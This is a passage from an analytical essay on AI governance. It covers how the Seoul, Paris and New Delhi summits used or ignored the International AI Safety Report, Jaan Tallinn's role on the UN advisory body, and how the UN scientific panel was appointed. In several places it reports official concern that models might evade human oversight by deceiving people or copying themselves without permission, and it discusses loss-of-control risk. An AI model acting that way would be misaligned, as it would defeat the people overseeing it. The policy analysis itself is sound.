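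| What comes first | Safety, together with innovation and inclusivity | Wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides | Access to AI resources for all countries |
| Who signed | Leaders' texts: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU, without China | 61 countries and regional blocs, including China but not the US or the UK | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, the UK and China |
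| Source | Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources | CSIS | Embassy of India, Belgrade |

### Seoul

The leaders in Seoul came closest to promising to use the report. In the annex they affirmed that they intended to draw on assessments such as this one "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". The next day the ministers noted that the interim report was out and resolved to work together on future reports.

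The ministers also wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

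The ministers' statement was firmer than the interim report from Bengio's team, which had called the plausibility of loss of control "highly contentious". The ministers asked for more data on the subject but did not mention that experts disagree about it. From a long list of harms, they singled out weapons and loss of control, which the Bletchley Declaration had already raised in similar terms. The UK had organised the Bletchley summit and also co-chaired the one in Seoul.

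It is therefore hard to credit the report with the content of the Seoul texts. Diplomats had probably agreed on most of the wording before the interim report came out. They may have learned from drafts, since many members of the Expert Advisory Panel worked for governments, but no record shows that they did. Boswell's idea of substantiation fits at least as well. The British and Korean hosts already had a safety programme, and an international scientific report gave them support for it.

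The Seoul summit secured the report's future. Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, also gave the report the host's public support, writing a foreword to the interim edition that mentioned "the possibility of autonomous systems exceeding human control". Ministers from France and India wrote forewords to the next two editions before their countries hosted summits, so readers can compare what each host endorsed in the report with what it then put in the declaration.

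### Paris

France had chosen a different theme long before the report's first full edition came out. In May 2024, the leaders in Seoul were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit". According to CSIS, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism, and his government built the event around investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries. It invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, compared with about 100 people from 30 countries at Bletchley. France also used the occasion to announce more than €109 billion of investment in AI.

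The hosts still welcomed the report. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) announced on 29 January that the report would inform the discussions in Paris. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, and her British counterpart, Peter Kyle, wrote a joint foreword calling it the foundation for "important discussions" at the summit and saying that nobody would adopt AI without safety. Guillaume Avrin, who coordinated AI policy for the French government, sat on the Expert Advisory Panel, so the government must have known what the report contained.

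The Standard's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) reported that Bengio presented his findings on 6 February at the École normale supérieure, a Paris university. CSIS found him "omnipresent" at the side events, but in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for a British defence think tank, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complained that France had sidelined the report's scientists in the main programme, under banners reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The organisers also included no follow-up with the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Campos is not a neutral observer, since he works on AI risk and later reviewed the 2026 edition informally. But Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* similarly found that the summit ignored the thresholds governments had promised in Seoul.

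The report had little time to affect the declaration. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that a text was ready for adoption on 7 February, nine days after the report's launch, with only "a minor update in the title" since the previous version. CSIS concluded that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. That is slightly too strong, because the signatories included "safe" in a list of qualities they wanted AI to have, though they did not explain what would make it unsafe.

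The Paris statement covered many of the report's topics, but this overlap is not evidence that the report influenced it. The January 2025 edition had sections on jobs, the environment and the global divide in AI research, and the governments took up versions of all three. Bengio is less well known for these subjects, and France had its own reasons to raise them. Macron, for instance, was promoting the country's nuclear power as a clean supply for data centres.

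The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for different reasons. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that governments should put growth ahead of safety. Zvi, a blogger who worries about catastrophic risk, wrote in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that the American delegation had demanded some of the weakening that safety advocates complained about, then declined to sign anyway.

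The British explanation was closer to the report's concerns. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Campos and Touzet thought the refusal might be a sign that Britain would defend the legacy of Bletchley. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal, partly because it would help British firms work with American partners. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, struggled to find anything in the text that the government could object to.

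If British ministers thought the declaration was weak on security, they could have cited the report in support. They had published it two weeks earlier, after the previous government commissioned it, and it had long sections on cyberattacks and biological weapons. But they did not mention it in the reasons they gave the BBC. This is evidence against even the weaker claim that the report had become useful to governments in disputes with each other.

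Bengio, speaking for himself, wrote on X that "the summit missed this opportunity", as quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). He also wrote that science shows AI poses major risks soon enough that leaders should take them "much more seriously". The January report had been more careful about timing, since its forecast depended on how fast AI progressed. As chair he could not tell governments what to do, but he could criticise them as a scientist. Euronews (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called the summit a "missed opportunity".

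Stephen Casper, who has helped write every edition, compared the Paris summit to a climate summit that courted the fossil fuel industry and ignored the IPCC. Others thought the report was the problem. An account of the summit published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, called the report "somewhat out of kilter" with a more pragmatic approach that preferred "tools not rules". It also said that a former Chinese ambassador to the UK suggested "TL;DR", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read". *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomed the move away from the language of AI safety, though as scholars at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI they had no obvious commercial reason to do so.

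### The United States and the 2026 edition

The United States withdrew its support for the report when the second full edition came out on 3 February 2026. Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Department of Commerce, which had previously represented the country, gave no explanation. The officials may have objected to the content, or the refusal may have been part of a wider retreat from international commitments, as the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January.

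The arrangement was less formal than "sign" suggests. A country supported the report by nominating one person to the Expert Advisory Panel and letting the writers print the country's name at the front. The US nominee in January 2025 was Saif M. Khan of the Commerce Department. Panel members have no veto and do not commit their governments to anything. Without US support, the report lost an influential name and, for the final version, a channel to the government of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based, but it needed neither to be published.

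The refusal fully accounts for the fall in the number of nominating countries, from 30 in Bengio's list of January 2025 to 29 in Bengio and colleagues' list of February 2026. The two lists are otherwise identical. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a notice on Bengio's website by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), also gives the number as 29. Readers of the launch announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), could easily have missed the change. It refers to nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct only because the EU, the OECD and the UN bring the total to 32.

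The change of president explains some of this but not the timing. Donald Trump took office nine days before the first full edition came out, and his administration still had a nominee on the panel in July 2025. By September its opposition had hardened. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes how the United States, at the UN Security Council, opposed all multilateral governance of AI. That policy did not have to cover a report that proposes no governance, so officials seem to have thought that even a name on a list would imply some agreement. This fits the credibility reading, because a government that regards talk of AI risk as an excuse for regulation has no use for the report's scientific standing and some reason to avoid adding to it.

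### New Delhi

India, like France, praised the report and then left it out. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, called safety and security "critical priorities" in his foreword to the 2026 edition. He singled out thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises certain precautions if a model turns out to have a certain ability. Bengio presented the report in New Delhi. Experts at a session about it warned that governments might be unprepared for AI systems that increasingly act on their own, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*.

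The declaration included none of this. It has seven themes, and security comes third, after access to AI resources and economic growth. The signatories agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". They did not mention thresholds or any specific way AI might cause harm. As in Paris, the report came late. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft of 10 February, a week after the report's launch. That draft is already marked "revised" on its cover page and differs from the final text in little more than grammar.

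The report also overlapped less with the New Delhi summit than with the Paris one, because the report and the summits had moved in opposite directions. Bengio and colleagues had just dropped the environment and the global divide to concentrate on risks at the frontier, while India made energy efficiency and wider access two of its main themes. That choice suggests that pleasing the next host was not the chair's main aim. Only the report's section on jobs has a clear counterpart in the declaration, which encourages retraining.

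Fortune (2026) reported 88 endorsements when the text appeared, a day later than expected, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. A larger group probably makes strong wording harder to agree on, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the thin content. At least 25 of the 27 countries whose ministers had described severe risks in Seoul also endorsed the New Delhi text, including the UK and the United States, and these governments had accepted much more specific language less than two years before.

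Washington's signature on the declaration is the most surprising, because it had refused to support the report about two weeks earlier. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the administration may be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation, but the report is non-binding too, so this does not explain why Washington treated the two differently. Their subject matter seems to have mattered more. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, called the progression from "safety" to "action" to "impact" in the summits' names "clearly a positive development" and criticised policy that focuses on "speculative risks". He also announced financing and technical help for countries that buy American AI. The declaration suited that export effort because it was about spreading the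 technology, whereas the report was about its dangers.

### Politics and commerce

The report's content cannot explain why the declarations changed. Between 2024 and 2026, its evidence on loss of control moved from mostly theoretical arguments to experiments, while the declarations went from citing "severe" risks to mentioning none. If governments had been responding mainly to the science, their wording would probably have grown somewhat stronger, or at least stayed the same.

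Changes of government explain part of the shift, most clearly in the United States. They do not explain it in France, where Macron was president both when the country signed the Seoul texts and when it hosted the Paris summit, or in India, where Narendra Modi was prime minister throughout. Britain changed its governing party in July 2024, but the new ministers kept funding the report's secretariat and kept Bengio as chair.

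Commercial rivalry fits more of the cases. OpenAI executives told Axios that government leaders in private meetings in Paris were more interested in getting data centres built than in safety. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes a similar shift in the G7 group of large advanced economies. The group's statements on AI moved from early enthusiasm to concern about safety and then to prosperity. The G7 did not commission Bengio's report, so its shift suggests a common cause outside the summits. A more cautious or more persuasive chair would have faced the same competition for investment.

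For the same reason, the Seoul declaration is only limited evidence of the report's influence. It named the report and covered related subjects, but its hosts cared about frontier risks. The Paris and New Delhi declarations, whose hosts cared about investment or development, did neither. In all three cases, the host's priorities predict the text better than the report's contents do.

The report's format made it easy to set aside. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. This description is fair, and it partly answers Kratsios's complaint about speculation by explaining why proof may come too late. But Bengio and colleagues don't say which mistake is worse, so a minister can accept every finding in the report and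 still decide to wait.

### Keeping the subject alive

The report may also have had influence outside the summit declarations. Officials dropped the Seoul promise about thresholds from the summit texts, but Bengio and colleagues continued to cover the idea, and Vaishnaw repeated it in his foreword. Participants still discussed loss of control at side events in Paris and in the New Delhi session on the report. Each edition has given researchers, and officials who are still interested, a reason to hold such meetings and a recent document to discuss.

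It is much less certain that the subject would have faded without the report. Companies kept publishing safety frameworks, and 12 issued or updated one in 2025, but they had committed to this separately in Seoul. After describing Bengio's busy schedule in Paris, CSIS noted that some governments "appear to be listening" and cited a new Chinese body meant as an answer to the Western safety institutes, but it offered no evidence that the report had prompted this. It also observed that the safety conversation was continuing among people who were already highly motivated, far from the main stage.

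Bengio has adapted to this position. "The ball is in policymakers' hands," he told Transformer at the launch of the second edition, adding that some concerns had been only theoretical until that year (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). By the summer of 2026 there were signs of renewed interest among national leaders. Brookings reports that G7 leaders met the heads of frontier AI companies in Évian, France, in the weeks around the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. If the declaration there returned to thresholds or loss of control, it would be better evidence of the report's influence than anything governments signed in Seoul, because Switzerland has no safety programme of its own to justify.

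## Jaan Tallinn on the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI

Unlike Bengio, members of the UN advisory body could recommend policy, but none of them had his final say over the text. Jaan Tallinn was one of 39 members, and was neither a co-chair nor one of the two rapporteurs, who normally lead the drafting of such reports. Any influence he had would have come from persuading his colleagues.

### The members

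UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the body on 26 October 2023. The UN had planned for "up to 32 experts" in its original call for members, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. After more than 2,000 nominations, Guterres chose 38 people and added his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, whose office ran the secretariat. The co-chairs were James Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation. The rapporteurs were Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University.

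Going by the job titles in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), 15 members were academics and nine held government, parliamentary or judicial posts. Five worked for technology companies: Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and Hugging Face. The other ten included Gill, Bremmer, a health executive and people from foundations and campaign groups. Some titles overlap, so one or two people might be counted differently. Tallinn is listed as co-founder of his Cambridge research centre, without his investments in AI companies, which makes him look like a civil society member.

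At least three of the 39 members meet the test for a catastrophic-risk researcher: Tallinn, Manyika and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction. Tallinn also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, according to his biography from the Singapore Conference on AI, *Jaan TALLINN* (2023). Of the three, only Tallinn had made catastrophic risk his main public cause, so a stricter test might exclude the other two. The body also included Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist known for auditing AI training data and criticising talk of existential risk.

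Guterres gave mixed signals about how much he wanted to hear on the subject. At the launch, he declined to enter into "a host of doomsday scenarios" and warned instead that malicious uses of AI could threaten trust and democracy (Science Foundation Ireland, *Abeba Birhane appointed to UN's new AI Advisory Body*, 2023). But in June he had welcomed the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The advisory body's terms of reference invited it to advise on the functions, form and timeline of a new agency.

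### Extreme risks in the two reports

The members finished their first report in under two months. The *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) begins its passage on risks with current and near-term harms, including discrimination by race or sex, disinformation, factual errors by chatbots and job losses. Extreme risks come at the end of a paragraph on "red lines", after autonomous weapons and police surveillance. The members noted concern about "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI", including the possibility of "an existential threat to humanity", and added in brackets that people disagree over whether and how to assess such threats. This is the report's only reference to an existential threat from AI.

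They then sorted AI's risks by who or what might be harmed: individuals, groups, society, the economy, ecosystems, and values and norms. The scheme does not list loss of control. The omission may not have been deliberate, since a scheme designed to identify the most vulnerable people has no obvious place for a danger to everyone. But it shows how a choice of categories can keep a subject off an agenda without anyone arguing against it.

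The UN AI Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its members presented extinction as a fear they had encountered in their consultations, and a footnote directs readers to the Statement on AI Risk. They wrote, "We do not know whether the utopian or dystopian future is more likely", and said they had concentrated on "near-term opportunities and risks". Present harms again take up far more space, with passages on bias, surveillance, disinformation, energy use, children and autonomous weapons. The members also urged governments to finish negotiating a treaty on such weapons by 2026.

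The phrase "uncontrollable or uncontainable" reappears near the end of the final report, which lists the prospect of someone developing such systems as one of several possible thresholds for creating a stronger international institution. Another is signs of "superintelligence", though the members added that no current system showed any. The interim report had listed loss of control as a concern, while the final report made it a possible reason for acting later. This gave it more potential consequence but no immediate effect.

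The consultations may help explain the emphasis. Between the two reports, the members held 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts. Three sessions covered peace and security, and others covered education, agriculture, gender, faith and the future of work. No session had AI safety or loss of control in its title. But the consultations included Bengio's institute, Mila, and the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, on which Bengio sat, so Tallinn was not the only person who could bring these concerns to the drafters.

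### The expert survey

For the final report, the members asked Gill's office to find out what experts around the world feared. The office ran the AI Risk Global Pulse Check from 13 to 25 May 2024. It first invited people from its own and the members' networks, including participants in the deep dives, and then looked for more in under-represented regions. 348 people from 68 countries replied. About half were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, and Americans made up 21% of all respondents.

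Respondents rated how worried they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread in the next 18 months". They used a five-point scale from "not concerned" to "very concerned", and the table combines the top two answers.

| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
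| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state groups | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised people | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals | 65% |
| Human rights violations | 61% |
| Use by companies that harms customers | 61% |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields | 58% |
| Environmental harms | 55% |
| Violation of intellectual property rights | 54% |
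| Harms to workers | 52% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

Loss of control falls under "unintended autonomous actions", for which the questionnaire gave the example "loss of human control over autonomous agents". This category ranked second from bottom. The low ranking is hard to interpret as evidence against Tallinn's side of the argument because the question covered only the period to November 2025. Someone who expected AI to escape human control in 2030 could truthfully have answered "not concerned". The survey also did not measure which harm respondents thought would be worst if it happened, and its list of harms did not include extinction. The respondents were not a random sample of experts.

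More surprisingly, experts from outside the Western group rated unintended autonomous actions higher than those within it, with averages of 3.28 and 2.95 on the five-point scale. Only one other harm, inaccurate information in critical fields, had a larger gap in that direction. This small survey doesn't support the common description of loss of control as a worry of rich countries.

The members used the survey mainly to convey urgency. They reported that seven in ten respondents were concerned or very concerned about AI harms overall, and they singled out the six top-ranked harms. They acknowledged that fewer than half were as worried about unintended harms, but added that one in six of those very concerned about such harms, perhaps a dozen people, expected AI agents to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025. Somebody involved in the drafting seems to have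 thought the subject deserved more attention than its ranking suggested.

They also used the differences between regions, and between men and women, to argue that any future expert panel should have a broad membership. The UN AI Advisory Body wanted that panel to survey experts every year, because the results "would help to shape the agenda" of governments' discussions. The wording of the questionnaire would therefore influence that agenda, and the 18-month limit shows how much could depend on the wording.

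### Seven recommendations, and no agency

The final report recommends seven new arrangements:

1. An independent international scientific panel on AI, with an annual report, quarterly digests on how AI could help with development, and extra reports on emerging issues.
2. A policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year, for governments and others.
3. An AI standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and technical standards and look for gaps.
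4. A capacity development network of centres that would train officials and researchers.
5. A global fund for AI, to help countries that cannot afford computing power, data and models.
6. A global AI data framework, with common principles for the data used to train AI.
7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat, to support the rest.

The fourth, fifth and sixth recommendations are meant to spread AI's benefits. None of the seven would limit what companies may build. In the interim report, the members had written that the public interest required "binding norms enforced by member states", but in the end they proposed none.

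The advisory body considered an international AI agency but decided against it for the time being. The agency could have set safety standards, monitored systems that might threaten international peace, investigated incidents and verified that countries met their obligations. The members compared several existing bodies, including the IAEA, and found that nuclear power was an imperfect model for AI. Nuclear materials are physical, unevenly distributed and largely under state control, whereas the most powerful AI is spread across companies and countries and is much easier to hide.

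The members' stated reasons for not recommending an agency with powers of enforcement were political as well as technical. They wrote that the case for one "has not been made thus far", and that governments had shown little appetite for an expensive new organisation. They had asked themselves "what could realistically be achieved within a year". This is close to what Bachrach and Baratz described, because if the experts left out an agency because they expected governments to reject it, governments did not have to reject it themselves. But the members also warned that, given the speed and opacity of AI, waiting for a threat to emerge could mean acting too late. As a first step, they suggested that the scientific panel commission research on when an agency might become necessary.

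The final report describes itself as a "majority consensus", although a consensus normally means that nobody objects strongly enough to block a text, not that a majority can outvote the rest. The phrase seems to mean that most members accepted the document as a whole and that nobody had to accept every point in it. The members also affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". The interim report from Bengio's team included the Irish nominee's objections under his name, but this report includes no votes or appendix of dissenting views, so a reader cannot tell whether Tallinn, or anyone else, argued unsuccessfully for an agency.

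### From recommendation to resolution

Governments took up the first two recommendations within days of the final report's release. On 22 September 2024, at a UN summit in New York, they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they committed to setting up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance.

The final report came too late to explain this. Diplomats had been negotiating the Compact for months, and drafts from the spring already contained a scientific panel. The interim report of December 2023 is a more likely explanation. In it, the members proposed regular expert assessments "in a manner similar to the IPCC" and named the Compact and the September summit as a way to get things done quickly. Gill's office also supported the work on the Compact, so its staff could have carried ideas either way between the members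 and the diplomats.

The Compact left the details to later talks, which Costa Rica's ambassador, Maritza Chan Valverde, and her Spanish counterpart oversaw, according to The Jakarta Post's *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* (2025). On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325, which covers both the panel and the dialogue. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, called the panel "the direct product" of the advisory body's recommendation. *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, from IISD, a Canadian think tank that follows UN negotiations, also traces the panel to that recommendation.

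The General Assembly kept much of the original design. The UN AI Advisory Body had suggested a panel of 30 to 50 independent experts serving in a personal capacity, and the Assembly settled on 40 and kept almost the same name. But governments replaced the quarterly digests with optional thematic briefs and cut the dialogues from two a year to one. They also excluded military AI, on which the advisory body had written at length. The resolution omits the only task that the body's members had explicitly tied to uncontrollable AI, which was to study when an agency might become necessary.

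Governments debated a proposal from the body's report and later adopted it in much the same words, which is good evidence that the body could influence governments' agenda. Nothing comparable happened to the International AI Safety Report at the Paris or New Delhi summits. But the proposal was not new, since Canada and France had announced plans in 2018 for an IPCC-style panel on AI. It was also cheap and obliged no government to regulate anything. Governments find proposals of this kind easiest to accept, and the body's members had chosen their proposals partly for that reason.

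### What can be traced to Tallinn

Nothing in the public record links Tallinn to a particular sentence or recommendation in either report. Neither report attributes passages to named members, and no colleague appears to have publicly described what he argued for.

Tallinn spoke briefly about the advisory body on a podcast with the physicist Steve Hsu in the spring of 2024, about halfway through its term. He attributed politicians' new interest in AI risk largely to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and mentioned the body as one of several international efforts. "We'll see what happens there," he added. Later in the conversation he said that after more than a decade of funding safety research he was moving towards "more direct action", and gave the UN group as an example, but he did not describe a plan for his role in it.

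In the same interview he listed his six policy priorities, which offer a rough way to look for his influence. He wanted:

- certification of the data centres that train the most advanced AI
- limits on how fast AI systems can run
- laws on liability
- labels on AI output
- "veto committees", which he called a more complicated idea and did not explain
- global off-switches

None of these is among the body's seven recommendations. The members did call for binding commitments and common standards to help people recognise AI-made images and audio, which is close to his point about labels. But labelling is a popular idea, and Tallinn called it the easiest of the six.

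The final report would probably have mentioned extinction even if Guterres had given Tallinn's seat to someone else. Its footnote to the Statement on AI Risk is a stronger hint of his influence, because he sits on the board of the organisation that published the statement, but Zeng and co-chair Manyika had signed it. The passages on uncontrollable AI and superintelligence also sound like him, but the drafters could have taken these points from their consultations or from the Secretary-General's own interest in an agency.

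The credibility explanation does not fit Tallinn much better. If the UN had wanted his name to reassure people who fear a catastrophe, it would presumably have put him forward. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*, from the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, introduced Manyika, Bremmer, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, with Schaake expected to join them. These were the two rapporteurs and people from large companies and governments. Tallinn was not among them, though one press event proves little. His seat may simply have given the body one more point of view.

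He has used a similar approach elsewhere. He told Hsu that he invests in AI companies partly "to basically have a voice" in them. In 2026 he acknowledged to Hsu that as Anthropic's board had grown, each stakeholder had less of a say. A member of a 39-person committee faces the same difficulty. In the same interview he compared the politics of AI to a game with four players: the AI companies, the US government, the Chinese government and the rest of the world. The rest of the world, which the UN report he helped to write was meant to involve, was "asleep at the wheel", he said, but could be formidable if it woke up.

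### Complaints about the membership

The most visible early criticism was about industry involvement. Gizmodo's *UN Asks Google, Microsoft to Help It Figure Out How Risky AI* made this criticism in its headline and noted that technologists had called for a pause in AI development that March. Mukherjee's launch report for Reuters, *United Nations creates advisory body to address AI governance*, also named the executives from Sony, OpenAI and Microsoft near the top, but did not criticise their selection. Only five of the 39 members were company employees, but one of them was co-chair.

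The final report does not read as if the companies controlled it. The body's members wrote that nobody should leave AI to "the whims of markets", complained that compliance with existing principles is mostly voluntary, and noted that companies often cite safety to justify keeping details of their systems secret. The donors they list are mainly governments, and none is an AI company. A sceptic could reply that criticism does companies little harm if the recommendations leave them free to carry on, and that an agency with inspectors would have threatened them more. The members attributed the lack of such an agency to governments' reluctance, and there is no evidence that the executives opposed one.

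Critics who complained at the time that this body gave catastrophic-risk views too much room are harder to find, and they would have found little to object to in its two reports. Ahmed (2026) later made a related charge against the UN scientific panel, alleging in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that it had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The same argument would have applied to Tallinn, who has a stake in Anthropic. He defends his investments by saying that he keeps them small to avoid speeding the companies up, and that they displace money from investors who do not care about safety.

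The text better supports people who think extreme risks had too little room, though they too seem to have published little about this body. The members chose a near-term focus, surveyed experts about the next 18 months and described their report as "grounded in fact", which implies that longer-term concerns are not. They put off the agency while conceding that a later response might come too late. In their defence, they had less than a year, and a report that began with extinction might have lost the support of governments that wanted help with computing power and training.

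Guterres has since returned to the question they postponed. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked governments to agree by the following year on a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight.

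## How the UN scientific panel was appointed and how independent it is

### The mandate and the search for members

In resolution 79/325, governments asked the UN scientific panel to assess existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, so the panel does no studies of its own. As chair of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio could decide to concentrate on emerging risks, but as co-chair of the UN panel he cannot remove opportunities from the mandate that governments set.

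The co-chairs take questions from the UN General Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027, so the members have little time to earn governments' trust before governments may decide whether to keep them. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, which the members finished within five months of their appointment. Its first full annual report is due in 2027.

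Secretary-General Guterres's call for candidates was open from 25 September to 31 October 2025. *Open Call for Candidates* described the position as unpaid. Applicants came from more than 140 countries. *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* lists the reviewers as the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Amandeep Singh Gill heads. Guterres published his list of 40 names on 4 February 2026.

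The selection criteria were expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. Governments also asked for "due consideration" of their own nominees, which let them promote candidates without choosing them. The United Nations lists these criteria in its public account but does not explain how the reviewers narrowed more than 2,600 candidates to 40.

The panel has 19 women and 21 men, from 37 countries. Most are academics, and their fields extend well beyond building AI models. For example, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics studies children's rights online, and Melahat Bilge Demirköz, a Turkish physicist, studies radiation in space. The panel is somewhat less geographically diverse than its members' nationalities suggest. Based on the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, eight people hold or have held posts at American universities, though the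 UN lists only two as Americans. Hoda Heidari, the Iranian member, works at Carnegie Mellon University. The members from Senegal and Latvia both work at Princeton, which has therefore reached the limit of two members per institution.

### The vote in the General Assembly

The Assembly would probably have approved the list without a vote if the United States had not asked for one. On 12 February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia all supported the list.

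The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, she added that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had picked the members.

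The complaint about selection has some basis, because the UN has explained so little about how it chose the members. The other objections are weaker. The panel is not even allowed to recommend policy, so Washington would cede no authority to it, and China has two of the 40 members, the same number as the United States. American diplomats had also let the resolution pass by consensus six months earlier. Lovelace said her government objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which might refer to its members, but her argument about the UN's mandate would apply whoever the members were.

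Ukraine supported the panel but abstained from the vote on its members because it objected to one of them, Andrei Neznamov of Russia, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. Ukraine's representative had "serious reservations" about Neznamov because of his links to Russian institutions, including Sberbank, which he saw as a potential conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject Neznamov alone.

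Lovelace's stated objections concerned the UN, authoritarian governments and the selection process. None was about Bengio, who was not yet co-chair. The United States had refused to back the second edition of his other report nine days earlier, but that does not show that his reputation had turned Washington against the UN panel too.

### The election of the co-chairs

The members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026. The resolution required one from a developed country and one from a developing country, so only about half the members were eligible for Bengio's post. The UN announced the result without saying who else stood or how many votes each candidate received. The members could also elect up to three vice-chairs, but the list at the front of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026)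 includes none.

Ressa co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler and faced years of online abuse and legal action under a previous government. She and her co-chair, Bengio, are well known for different causes. She warns publicly about disinformation roughly as forcefully as he warns about loss of control.

Bengio is the only one of the 40 who clearly qualifies as a catastrophic-risk researcher. The UN's biographies of the other 39 contain no reference to catastrophic risk. The closest is Maximilian Nickel of Meta, who leads research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), followed by Qinghua Lu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, who has contributed to work on AI safety. But the biographies are only a sentence or two long, so some of these members may have signed the Statement on AI Risk or written about catastrophic risk. At least one panel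 member therefore qualifies, compared with at least three of the 39 members of the UN advisory body.

Bengio has few obvious allies on the panel, so he cannot rely on a majority to steer it towards catastrophic risk. If its reports cover the subject at length, he may have used his position effectively, or members who never campaigned on it may think the evidence deserves the space. Support from those members would help him more than a panel that already agreed with him, which governments could easily dismiss. Specialists in other fields may also defer to a Turing Award winner on how AI systems behave, and an outsider would struggle to distinguish that from agreement.

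The post also gives Bengio a platform. The co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, and UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) is an automatically generated record of the session. Many delegates asked about access to computing power, training for officials, or languages that AI serves badly. In his final answers, Bengio discussed the autonomy of AI systems, then AI companies' plans for systems that design their own successors. He said the forthcoming report covered that question "very briefly" and that it deserved more. Ressa dealt with languages, agriculture and children. Bengio was responding to delegates, since Russia had asked about self-improving AI and Indonesia about the most important unanswered question in the science, but he chose to take up these questions first from among dozens.

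### Rules the governments did not write

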